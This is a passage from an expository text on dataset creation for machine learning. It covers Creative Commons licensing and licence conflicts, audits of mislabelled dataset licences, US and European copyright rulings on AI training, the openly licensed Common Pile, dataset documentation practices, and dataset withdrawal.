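Creative Commons licences don't cover the privacy and publicity rights of other people in a picture. Someone who puts the current version of a licence on a self-portrait agrees not to use their own privacy rights to block uses that the licence allows. A photographer who licenses a picture of someone else can't make that agreement for them.

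### Reading a licence as consent

Every Creative Commons licence requires people who share a work to credit its creator (BY, for attribution). Some licences add conditions. ShareAlike (SA) requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence, NonCommercial (NC) prohibits commercial use, and NoDerivatives (ND) prohibits publishing adaptations.

These conditions affect dataset creators more than companies that train models in private. In its advice on training data, Creative Commons explains that BY, SA and ND apply only when somebody shares the work or an adaptation publicly, while NC applies to any use that needs permission under copyright. A team that publishes 5,000 photographs therefore has to credit every photographer, which a company that keeps its copies private may never have to do.

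The conditions of a Creative Commons licence don't apply where a copyright exception allows the use. *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training*, published by Creative Commons, says the conditions have limited effect on reuse by machines because training is often lawful without permission. The organisation reviewed its advice on choosing a licence in September 2026 and left it largely unchanged, but conceded in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* that licensing alone can't solve the problems AI creates for sharing.

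The YFCC100M team was mostly right that Creative Commons licences let it publish Flickr pictures, but permission to copy a picture isn't consent to every use of it. In 2019 it emerged that IBM had used about a million Flickr photographs under these licences for face recognition, without asking the photographers or the people shown. According to Creative Commons, some Flickr users were dismayed, particularly because IBM stood to profit.

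Orr and Crawford found that dataset creators treated licences as a guide to what they could do as well as what they couldn't. A team that relies on a licence must also follow its conditions, and it can easily forget to credit people when its dataset lists 100 million pictures. Anyone who breaks a condition of a Creative Commons licence loses the licence. Under version 4.0 they get it back automatically if they fix the mistake within 30 days of discovering it, but older versions don't have this rule.

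A photographer who regrets choosing a Creative Commons licence can't revoke it. They can stop offering the picture and ask users to remove their name, but anyone who already has a copy may keep using and sharing it.

### Merging three sources

Suppose the three researchers find 2,000 photographs under CC BY in one place, 2,000 under CC BY-SA in another and 1,000 under CC BY-NC in a third. The licence they can put on the result depends on whether they keep the photographs separate, which makes a collection, or blend them into something new, which makes an adaptation. Creative Commons' *4.4 Remixing CC-Licensed Work* compares a collection to a TV dinner, with each food in its own compartment, and an adaptation to a smoothie.

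Suppose researchers publish a folder of 5,000 whole photographs, with a separate file of box positions, and 1,000 of the photographs are licensed CC BY-NC while the rest allow commercial use. The dataset is most likely a collection, so each photograph keeps its own licence, and the researchers can license only their boxes and their selection. Putting CC BY on the folder wouldn't permit commercial use of the BY-NC pictures. If the researchers want companies to be able to use the whole dataset, they must leave those 1,000 pictures out. Otherwise they can release all 5,000 for non-commercial use and list each picture's author, source and licence, so that a company can pick out the other 4,000.

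The researchers might also want to make composite pictures by cutting a pedestrian out of one photograph and pasting her into another. A composite that involves enough creative choice to have its own copyright is an adaptation, and some photographs cannot be combined in an adaptation because their licences are incompatible.

| Licences of the pictures in one composite | Licence for the composite |
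|---|---|
| BY and BY-SA | BY-SA |
| BY and BY-NC | BY-NC is the simplest choice |
| BY-SA and BY-NC | None |
| All three | None |

Combining a Creative Commons BY-SA picture with a BY-NC picture in a composite creates a licence conflict. An adaptation of a BY-SA picture must itself be BY-SA, which allows commercial use, but the BY-NC photographer has ruled that out. The researchers could ask one of the photographers for wider permission, or make composites only from pictures with compatible licences.

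Creative Commons admits that the line between a collection and an adaptation varies between countries and that judges can disagree about it. Cropping a photograph or blurring a face automatically probably involves too little creativity to count as an adaptation, but translating a text normally counts as one.

Merging existing datasets can raise a further problem in Europe, where a special database right protects the investment in compiling data. Under version 4.0 of the licences, some uses of a database protected by this right count as adaptations even if no item is altered. A European team that copied large parts of a BY-SA dataset and a BY-NC dataset into its own could therefore face the same licence conflict, though an American team might not. Creative Commons' *Content mining* also warns that a dataset may be an adaptation if it is a modified version of an earlier one.

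### How often the stated licence is wrong

A team can check a dataset's licence correctly and still get the wrong answer because a website lists the wrong licence. Mahari and colleagues checked 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. They recorded the licences listed on three sites where people find datasets, then searched the creators' pages and papers for a licence meant for the data. When they found several, they used the strictest terms.

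| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same kind of licence as the researchers found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Listing too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Datasets listed as open to commercial use | 519 | 462 | 351 |
| Of those, restricted by their creators | 58 | 122 | 7 |

For most of the "too permissive" listings, the site gave no licence, although the creators had forbidden commercial use. A cautious team would probably notice the missing licence and look further.

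A wrong listed licence is more dangerous than a missing one because it gives a team no reason to look further. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use, 122 were restricted by their creators to non-commercial or academic use. For another 164, researchers found no licence for the data. Contributors to such sites had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

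These rates don't describe datasets in general. Five of the 44 collections supplied 92 per cent of the 1,858 datasets, so the habits of a few teams could have a large effect. The researchers also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence because the terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models. It is disputed whether those terms bind people who only download the output.

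Even after this checking, 31 per cent of the datasets had no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that such datasets can often be treated as open to commercial use because their creators set no conditions. This reading is generous, since copyright applies without a notice and a creator who sets no conditions hasn't normally given permission.

The audit also recorded the licences that creators gave their datasets without checking whether they had the right to grant them. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), a later audit from the same initiative, traced nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets back to their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80 per cent of the source material in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A team that checks only a dataset's licence will miss most of these restrictions.

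### What American courts have decided

American law allows fair use, an exception to copyright that courts judge case by case. They consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to language models. Each ruled for the AI company in their case on training, but for different reasons.

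In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use because the model learned from them to produce something different. He also ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a general library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, even though Anthropic later used some of them for training.

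Security also mattered in Alsup's ruling. He compared Anthropic's library with Google's scanned books, which Google and its partner libraries had guarded carefully. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) quotes his criticism that Anthropic's copies "lacked internal controls limiting access and use".

Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement was approved in July 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The company paid for how it had obtained the books, although the settlement is sometimes described as the price of training on them without permission.

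The case is a serious warning to people who compile datasets but don't train models, because the piracy claims didn't depend on training. Someone who downloads books from a pirate site and puts them in a dataset could face the same claims. Publishing the dataset would expose them to another claim, because copyright owners also control distribution. They couldn't simply rely on Alsup's ruling on training, which was about a company's use of books in its own models, not about giving copies to other people.

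In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued hadn't produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with competing works. His ruling left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them. Dataset creators may therefore still face claims over how they obtained books, even if a court excuses training on them.

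The first appeal ruling on fair use and AI training went against the developer on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had built a search tool for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its training data included questions and answers that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and that ROSS's use wasn't fair. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

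People disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there is hardly any other way to express the idea. The court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so it didn't settle the question for chatbots.

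The ruling matters more directly to people who make labelled datasets. A team that pays workers to rewrite another company's annotations for a rival product is in much the same position as ROSS and its contractor. Mahari and colleagues argued in 2023 that fair use was less likely to cover a dataset made specifically for training, because a developer who trains on it uses it for its original purpose. Someone who labels 5,000 street photographs usually does so to train a model, unlike a novelist writing a book.

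None of these cases decides whether the three researchers may publish their 5,000 photographs. They could argue that their purpose is non-commercial and that they don't compete with the photographers, but each full-size picture they publish could replace the original. Publishing a table of links instead would reduce that risk, though they would still have copied the pictures while building and labelling the dataset.

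### Europe's exceptions and the LAION case

The European Union has no general fair use rule, but a 2019 directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Research organisations may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners can't opt out. Anyone else may do so for any purpose, including AI training, unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form.

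The photographer Robert Kneschke tested these rules by suing LAION in Hamburg. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website to check that the caption matched it, then listed a link to it in a dataset. The agency's terms forbade automated downloading.

The Hamburg regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It held that building a dataset could count as research even if it didn't immediately produce a discovery, and that it didn't matter that companies could also use the free dataset. The judges suggested in passing that a ban in ordinary prose might count as a machine-readable opt-out, since software can now interpret prose. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court upheld the result but took a stricter view of opt-outs. It found that the agency's prose ban was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made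 its copy, so the general exception applied as well. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

This ruling is the most useful one for people who compile datasets because it concerns a dataset creator, not a model developer. A European university team has a good argument that it may copy pictures to check or label them. A company has to look for opt-outs first, and a ban written in prose today may count even though one from 2021 did not.

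The exceptions cover copying for analysis but don't generally allow a team to publish the works. LAION published links to the pictures, so the courts didn't have to decide whether it could distribute the pictures themselves. A team that wants to distribute image files needs a licence from each photographer.

A project can also fall under several countries' laws. If one researcher downloads pictures in Hamburg, a contractor labels them in Kenya and a colleague publishes them from Boston, a step that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

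### The Common Pile

A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by using only works that are in the public domain or openly licensed. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text is enough to train a useful language model. They assembled eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, program code and transcripts of online videos.

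The dataset's creators accepted only licences that allow anyone to use, change and share a work for any purpose. CC BY and CC BY-SA qualify, but licences that forbid commercial use (NC) or sharing modified versions (ND) do not. They also left out text written by language models, because it is unclear whether someone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

The hardest problem was licence laundering, where someone republishes a work under a licence the copyright owner never granted, such as by uploading a television programme to YouTube and marking it CC BY. The team therefore hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own openly licensed material, and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. It also rejected several ready-made collections because it didn't trust their licence information.

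Web pages needed manual checks too. A program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a suitable Creative Commons notice, but a program can't reliably tell which part of a page a notice refers to, and it may be only one photograph. The team therefore checked the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text and kept only those where everything had a Creative Commons licence. This was much slower than filtering by notice.

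To compare the Common Pile with other collections, the team trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web text, did better on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on school science and academic knowledge. It did noticeably worse on everyday common sense.

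The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training compute on more than half of the tests, with especially good results in programming. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size.

These are fair comparisons of the data, but the rival models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. The team didn't have enough text to match that amount of training. Even to reach 2 trillion tokens, it had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repeating text that often probably brings smaller gains. The results therefore support using open text for a modest model, but they don't show that open text could replace everything in the largest training sets.

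### Objections to using only open data

Checking licences takes time and money. Baack and colleagues, a group convened by Mozilla and the research organisation EleutherAI, note that a team may need lawyers in several countries to find out whether a work is in the public domain. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books published between 1929 and 1989 are free to use because their copyright was not renewed, but nobody has identified all the titles. Many other public-domain books exist only on paper, and Google doesn't give unrestricted bulk access to the ones it has scanned. A small team can avoid this work by reusing the Common Pile, but then it depends on another team's checks.

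Kandpal and colleagues warn that those checks may have missed some text with a false licence, that owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the text in late 2024, and that a public-domain government report may quote a book still in copyright. Open text therefore still carries some legal risk, though less than scraped text.

Narrow coverage is harder to fix. The Common Pile is mostly in English, and patents are its second-largest source. It has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport, which may explain the weak results on common sense. The audit of fine-tuning datasets similarly found that datasets restricted to non-commercial use covered more varied tasks and topics than those open to companies. A stricter definition of "open" would narrow the choice further. KL3M, another text collection, excludes even CC BY-SA material and as a result contains almost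 nothing but government documents.

As Kandpal and colleagues concede, an author who chose an open licence may not have had language models in mind. Crediting authors is simple when a team publishes their texts in a dataset, but much harder when a model trained on those texts produces an answer.

Openly licensed pictures are relatively scarce. CommonCanvas, a collection for training image generators, has about 70 million Creative Commons images, roughly half of one per cent of the 12.8 billion links in CommonPool. The three researchers need only 5,000 street scenes, so CommonCanvas would be large enough if enough of its pictures show wet crossings at night. They would still have to decide how to handle the faces in those pictures.

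## Documenting, maintaining and withdrawing datasets

Someone who downloads the three researchers' 5,000 street photographs gets the pictures and the boxes around the pedestrians, but can't tell which licences the team checked, which search words it used or what its filter removed unless the team wrote this down. An engineer who wants a pedestrian detector for Nairobi, for example, needs to know that all the search words were English.

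### What the formats cover

The best-known documentation format is modelled on the datasheets used in electronics, which manufacturers supply with every component to list its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They advise teams to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group at the matching stage. This way, for example, a team sees the question about consent while it can still ask people for it.

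Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in datasheets, because they hope creators will think about their choices while answering the questions and perhaps change them. They also warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, since readers have to rely on what the creators report.

Other formats are for particular kinds of data or readers.

| Format | Meant for | What creators supply |
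|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Written answers to several dozen questions |
| Data statement | Language datasets | Who the speakers and labellers are, and which variety of a language they use |
| Nutrition label | People choosing between datasets | A short list of "ingredients", with alerts about licence limits and possible harms |
| Data card | Any dataset | Where the data came from, how the team collected them, whom they represent, and ethical concerns |
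| Croissant | Search tools and other software | Up to 30 separate fields, 20 of them on responsible AI |

The formats overlap, and their designers borrow from each other. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) revised their format after comparing it with datasheets, and the second version of the nutrition label includes some questions taken directly from datasheets.

Croissant differs most from the others because software can read it. Hugging Face and two other large data platforms, Kaggle and OpenML, support it. Part of a Croissant file for the street photographs might look like this:

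```
"name": "Street Crossings",
"inLanguage": "en",
"rai:dataLimitations": "Only 212 photographs show night scenes."
```

The prefix "rai" marks a field from the responsible-AI extension. A search tool could use such fields to list every dataset with English captions. A program can also check that the limitations field isn't empty, but it can't verify that 212 is correct.

### A specimen datasheet

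The table below answers six datasheet questions, slightly shortened, for the street photographs. The figures are invented.

| Question | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To advance research. | To train and test programs that find pedestrians at road crossings. Nobody should use it to recognise individuals. |
| What larger set is it a sample of, and does it represent that set? | Images from the web. | Pictures from a web archive whose captions contain one of 14 English street words. About 3,900 of the 5,000 show Europe or North America, and 212 show night scenes. |
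| Does it contain errors? | As with any dataset, some errors may remain. | We checked 200 random photographs and found 14 with a missing or misplaced box. The true share is probably between 4 and 11 per cent. |
| Did the people shown consent? | Not applicable, because the images are public. | No. We contacted nobody. We blurred the faces that a detector found, but 9 of 200 random photographs still showed a clear face. |
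| Who labelled the data, and for what pay? | Trained annotators, who received fair pay. | One labeller, for $20 an hour. The attached instructions told her to ignore people on posters. |
| Who maintains it? | Please contact the authors. | Our lab's data manager, until June 2029. Nobody has agreed to do it after that. |

The uninformative answers would pass an automated check for blank fields, but they wouldn't help the engineer in Nairobi. The useful answers took more work, because somebody had to open 200 photographs and count. Some of them would also help a hostile reviewer or a lawyer.

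Real datasheets contain empty answers too. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, quote a datasheet that answers a question about a list of corrections with "Not at present, but we will create one as necessary". The researchers studied ten datasheets and ten model cards, which are similar documents about models. They found plenty of information that software engineers could use, but also repetition and uneven detail. They had looked for good examples, so ordinary datasheets are probably worse.

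### How much creators write down

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that most had no documentation. Hugging Face gives creators a template for a dataset card, the page that introduces a dataset. About 58 per cent of the datasets had a file for the card, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets, or 30.9 per cent, had a card with any text.

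Those 7,433 datasets accounted for 95 per cent of downloads, so most downloads came with some documentation even though most datasets had none. Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 per cent had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads.

Even the popular cards contained little about risks. The template's section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1 per cent of their text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70 per cent. Yang and colleagues used a program that looked for the template's headings with text beneath them, so a vague sentence could count as a completed section.

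Basic facts about where the data came from are often missing too. In a closer reading of 321 Hugging Face cards, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 18 per cent identified the people who had produced the source data. More than half of the template's 19 subsections were empty in at least 57 per cent of the cards.

Research papers contain more information than the cards do. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked 602 papers about datasets, mostly popular ones, for the information that belongs in Croissant's 30 fields. The average paper covered 19.2 fields, or 64 per cent. Almost all the papers named the dataset and its creators, and more than 90 per cent mentioned limitations. Fewer than a quarter reported when the team had collected the data or what was missing from the collection. A language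 model checked 500 of the papers without human review, so the averages are approximate.

*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter standard, scoring 25 NeurIPS datasets with a guide based on the principles of archivists and data librarians. An archive normally has a written policy on what to keep and discard, and a date for reconsidering each decision. Machine-learning researchers more often present a dataset's size as an achievement, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that these researchers struggled to apply standard curation principles.

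Part of the trouble was the scoring guide. Some terms have different meanings in the two fields, evaluators could interpret the criteria in several ways, and it was unclear how much a dataset's creators should have to document. A low score could therefore reflect a misunderstanding as well as poor work.

### Why the documents stay thin

Writing documentation takes time and brings little credit. In *Healthsheet* (2022), Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues interviewed 21 experts while adapting datasheets to medical data. One said there weren't good incentives to give people credit for such work. The original datasheets paper had 574 citations by then, but the researchers reported that only a few of the citing works included a datasheet.

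The same interviews suggest that missing documentation creates work later. One expert described going back and forth with a data provider to learn whether "sex" meant sex at birth or what patients reported themselves. Another thought a good datasheet would save a team from answering the same questions repeatedly.

Even people with time to answer the datasheet questions can find them hard. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 employees of one large technology company in 2022 about their current habits, asked them to answer the questions for a dataset they had recently used, and then interviewed them again.

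The participants thought documentation was useful, but they had no regular method for it. They mostly recorded whether a dataset was approved for a particular use, and gave less thought to whether anyone should use it and what might go wrong. They didn't connect the datasheet questions with possible harm, although some of them are about consent and the treatment of workers. They also had trouble imagining what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. Those whose data arrived in a continuous stream weren't sure what counted as one dataset.

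Dividing the work makes the gaps in documentation worse. Orr and Crawford point out that when different people build different parts of a dataset, nobody can vouch for all of it. If the person writing the street-photograph datasheet didn't hire the labeller, they have to ask someone what she was paid. But Heger's participants typically didn't ask anyone when they couldn't answer a question.

Some creators have legal reasons to write less. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues concede in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022) that a team withdrawing a dataset for legal reasons may not be able to explain them fully without risking liability. A cautious university lawyer might similarly object to "No. We contacted nobody" in the specimen datasheet. It is unknown how often lawyers remove such sentences, because outsiders rarely see the drafts.

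Zamir's belief that reviewers punish admitted limitations comes from experience, but none of these studies compares acceptance rates for frank and guarded papers. In the CroissantMiner figures, more than 90 per cent of papers mentioned limitations, which suggests that fear of reviewers doesn't stop most researchers from mentioning them. It may still affect which limitations they mention, since admitting that a dataset covers only English is safer than admitting that one box in fourteen is wrong.

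### Automatic documentation

Many people want software to handle dataset documentation. Heger's participants asked for as much automation as possible. According to Arda and colleagues, creators added more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face in 2025. Even producing a Croissant metadata file can be awkward. In a survey of authors with papers accepted to the NeurIPS 2025 dataset track, 16 per cent reported trouble with their submission, mostly with hosting the data or generating this file.

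Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that read a dataset paper and fill in the 30 fields. The best system had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, read the whole paper once. Four designs that split the job into several steps did worse than a single reading by the same model. All the systems did worst on long answers about responsible AI, which often depend on facts scattered through a paper.

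Newer models may extract these facts better, but only if the paper states them. In the 102 papers checked by hand, 35.6 per cent of the responsible-AI fields had no answer in the paper, compared with 11.9 per cent of the basic fields. A system should leave such fields blank, but one designed to be helpful may fill them with guesses.

Machine-readable fields can be ambiguous too. The human checkers disagreed about who a dataset's "publisher" was because the word could mean the website hosting it, the conference that published the paper, or the creators' employer.

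For *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. They then had language models write cards describing each model or dataset from the paper alone. Systems that filled in more of the card tended to be less faithful to the source. The ethics sections in drafts by three models were very similar, mostly because the documents contained so little on the subject.

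Automation therefore works best for facts that a team has already recorded, such as file sizes, licences and dates. A program could also draft the specimen datasheet's answer about errors, but only after someone had checked the 200 photographs. If it wrote a fluent answer without that check, readers would find the gap harder to notice than a blank field.

### Does documentation change behaviour?

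Supporters hope datasheets will make creators more careful and help users choose suitable data. Research has mostly measured other things, such as how many datasets are documented and how complete the documentation is.

The link between documentation and downloads is only a correlation. Good documentation may attract users, but a well-funded team is also more likely to produce both a popular dataset and a full card, and creators may improve a card after people start asking questions. Yang and colleagues also had people rate dataset cards and found that fuller content improved their opinion of a card, but these ratings don't show whether fuller cards help people choose better data.

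The best evidence that writing a datasheet can help comes from a single case. Bandy and Vincent wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models, and found that it contained several thousand duplicates and heavily overrepresented certain genres. By then, companies had already trained models on the collection. The case shows that a datasheet's questions can lead someone to examine the data properly, though other researchers might have found the duplicates with a simple program.

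Heger's study offers weaker evidence in the other direction, since 14 people answered the questions without thinking much about harm. But they were describing datasets that already existed, so they had few choices left to change. They also received the questions in a plain Word document, without the usual advice on when to answer them. Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as a test of datasheets.

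None of these studies compares teams that used a datasheet from the start with similar teams that didn't. A researcher could randomly assign half of a group of new projects to use one, then count how many teams in each half asked for consent, checked their labels or changed their sources. Another experiment could give users the same datasets with and without documentation and see whether they avoided the unsuitable ones.

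Readers can also ignore a frank warning. CommonPool's datasheet included a warning that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data, but people kept downloading it. The warning may have made some of them more careful, but nobody has measured that.

### After release

All the creators Orr and Crawford interviewed said that people had used their datasets in unexpected ways. Some had built tests of how well models understand language, which other people used to test how well models write. Researchers studying opinions in text used a set of product reviews meant for recommendation systems. IEMOCAP, the recordings of emotional expression, began as a by-product of one research project.

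New uses of a dataset can be good. Camacho-Collados said other teams were able to extend Words in Context because its creators released it openly with enough documentation. But a dataset that suits one purpose may suit another badly. The street photographs could train a crossing signal reasonably well and still be useless for counting how many people in a city use wheelchairs.

Companies are among the main users of research data. Harper, who worked on the film-rating dataset MovieLens, called the industrial research community "huge and data-starved", and Wang thought that creating datasets was probably more valuable to industry than to universities. Critics call it "data laundering" when companies benefit commercially from material that universities or non-profits collected for research. It is unclear how common this is, because outsiders can usually tell that a company has used a dataset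 only when the company's researchers cite it.

Creators can forbid commercial use in their terms, but they usually can't tell whether anyone has read or followed them. Nagel said Common Crawl had "no practical way to enforce our terms of use". GLUE combines several older datasets, and its creators wanted users to credit the people who made them. When they noticed a paper that didn't, they wrote to its authors, which takes time and works only for published research.

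The creators of a dataset can't correct or delete a copy that someone else controls. A member of the public uploaded TweetEval to Hugging Face and removed the credit to its original creators. Even public corrections may not reach users. Researchers found that up to 10 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image benchmarks, had duplicates in the training data. They released a version with replacement images, but others kept using the original.

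Datasets also become outdated as the world changes. For example, face-detection models trained on pictures taken before 2020 had few examples of people in masks to learn from. Hutchinson and colleagues want every dataset to have a named maintainer, and they pass on an engineer's advice to treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent". Zamir suggested that download pages list newly discovered faults and point to better alternatives. This would take little work, but somebody would have to keep the pages updated.

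Creators often give up responsibility for a dataset when they lose control of it. One YFCC100M creator told Orr and Crawford that after a certain moment a dataset "is owned by the community". Nagel argued that users must decide what their own country's law allows, which is reasonable, since an American non-profit can't advise every user in Brazil or Japan. But users can't fix everything. Someone who trains a model on C4 may not know that its word list removed pages, and can't restore them without rebuilding the dataset.

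Company lawyers shaped several datasets but rarely examined the data. If the creators don't examine it before release, users have to, and they know less about how it was collected.

### Retiring a dataset

Creators seldom withdraw a dataset voluntarily. Zamir said it mostly happens because of copyright problems or inappropriate content. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues looked at six prominent cases, and in each one outsiders had criticised the dataset.

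| Dataset | Criticism | What its creators did and said |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Offensive categories for people | Removed over 600,000 images and published an analysis of the categories |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Slurs used as labels | Withdrew it, explained why and asked users to delete their copies |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Private people among the "celebrities", without their consent | Removed it without explanation on its website; Microsoft told a newspaper that the research challenge was over |
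| Duke MTMC | Breach of the university's research ethics rules | Removed it; a lead author apologised in the student newspaper |
| MegaFace | Possible breach of Illinois biometric law | Withdrew it, saying it had met its goals and was a burden to maintain |
| HRT Transgender | YouTube videos collected without their makers' consent | Took the page down; the lead researcher said it had held only links |

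Only the creators of Tiny Images publicly asked people to stop using the data. Someone who found the MS-Celeb-1M page gone could easily have thought the link was broken. Microsoft removed that dataset in 2019, and less than two months later somebody uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. Hundreds of later papers used data from MS-Celeb-1M.

Derived datasets can also stay in use after their source is withdrawn, as the CIFAR benchmarks did after the withdrawal of Tiny Images. Users can't tell whether the reason for withdrawing the original applies to the derivative unless somebody checks.

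Luccioni, Corry and colleagues propose a framework with three elements: a public report on each withdrawal, a permanent identifier for each dataset, and a central repository that lists which datasets are active, changed or withdrawn. The report has six parts:

- the reasons for the withdrawal, including who might be harmed
- a plan for ending access, telling users and dealing with derived datasets
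- a way to appeal against the decision
- a timetable, which can be short if the harm is urgent
- rules for keeping a sealed copy and deciding who may see it
- a check by conferences that new papers don't use withdrawn data

The report uses an imaginary dataset called FaceFeels as an example. The dataset contains six million faces that a laboratory scraped to train emotion detectors. The laboratory decides to withdraw it because the people shown never consented and scientists dispute whether faces reliably reveal emotions. The laboratory emails everyone who downloaded the data and names one person they can contact. It also finds a copy on another site and asks the administrators to remove it within 30 days and put a notice in its place.

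The laboratory can do this because it kept a list of email addresses. If the three researchers had let people download their photographs anonymously, they could only post a public notice. The framework therefore depends partly on decisions creators make at release, when they are unlikely to be thinking about withdrawal.

A sealed copy of a withdrawn dataset is worth keeping because a court may need it as evidence and researchers may want to study how the faults affected models. Complete openness can be harmful, as LAION found when a list of its deletions would have revealed where to find abuse images. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues allow for delayed or less specific explanations in such cases.

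The framework can't recall private copies of a dataset, and someone has to pay for a central repository and keep it up to date. If a company publicly promises to follow the framework and then doesn't, American regulators can treat the broken promise as a deceptive business practice. This makes the promise more valuable to the public, but it may also discourage cautious companies from making it.

The framework doesn't seem to have become normal practice, since most of the withdrawals Sony's team counted in 2025 came without a stated reason. Some of them predate the framework, so the count is only a rough guide.

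Withdrawing a dataset usually doesn't affect the models already trained on it, but regulators can sometimes require a company to delete those too. In a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo-storage company Ever had to delete the models it had built with its customers' pictures, as well as the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Ever had misled its customers about how it used their photographs, so other faulty datasets may not lead to the same order.

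### The Darfur images

Since copies are so hard to recall, creators have the most control before they release anything. In 2016 Amnesty International asked volunteers to search satellite pictures of Darfur, in western Sudan, for villages damaged or destroyed in the conflict there. According to Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020), 28,600 people from 147 countries labelled 2.6 million small squares of land. Machine-learning researchers then used the labels to train a model that could search a much larger area. Cornebise, Worrall and colleagues describe the aim in *Witnessing atrocities* as gathering evidence to support survivors' testimony.

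Before sharing any data with partners, Amnesty considered how graphic the material was, whether the labels were reliable, and who might misuse them. Depending on the answers, it could keep the data private, share them with vetted partners, or publish them. It concluded that a map of intact and destroyed villages "could be incredibly harmful in the wrong hands".

The team never released the dataset. Cornebise told Orr and Crawford that there was no map of Darfur, so publishing the locations risked "painting a target on the villages". He also worried that a military or terrorist organisation might use the team's tools.

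Although the data was withheld from the public, Amnesty continued the research with the company Element AI, which reused the volunteers' labels and trained a new model. In a test, the model found 81 per cent of the squares that people had marked as containing destruction, and 85 per cent of its alerts were correct. The researchers could publish these results and describe their methods without revealing the locations.

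The drawback of the decision was that outside researchers couldn't check the labels or easily replace them. Amnesty estimated that one set of high-resolution images of the whole region would cost several million dollars. An army might be able to afford that, so keeping the pictures private may not have protected the villages much. Releasing the labels would probably have been more dangerous, because they would have saved an attacker from searching 2.6 million squares for places where people still lived.

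## What shared guidance could require, and who could set it

Amnesty had long experience of armed conflict when it decided not to release the Darfur images. A doctoral student with a similar dataset might have nobody to ask. Several groups have tried to write advice that any team could use, and a few organisations can now require teams to follow some of it.

### Three sets of proposals

Orr and Crawford turned the advice of the creators they interviewed into seven recommendations:

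1. Collect varied data, then audit what the dataset contains.
2. Check and clean the data to improve its quality.
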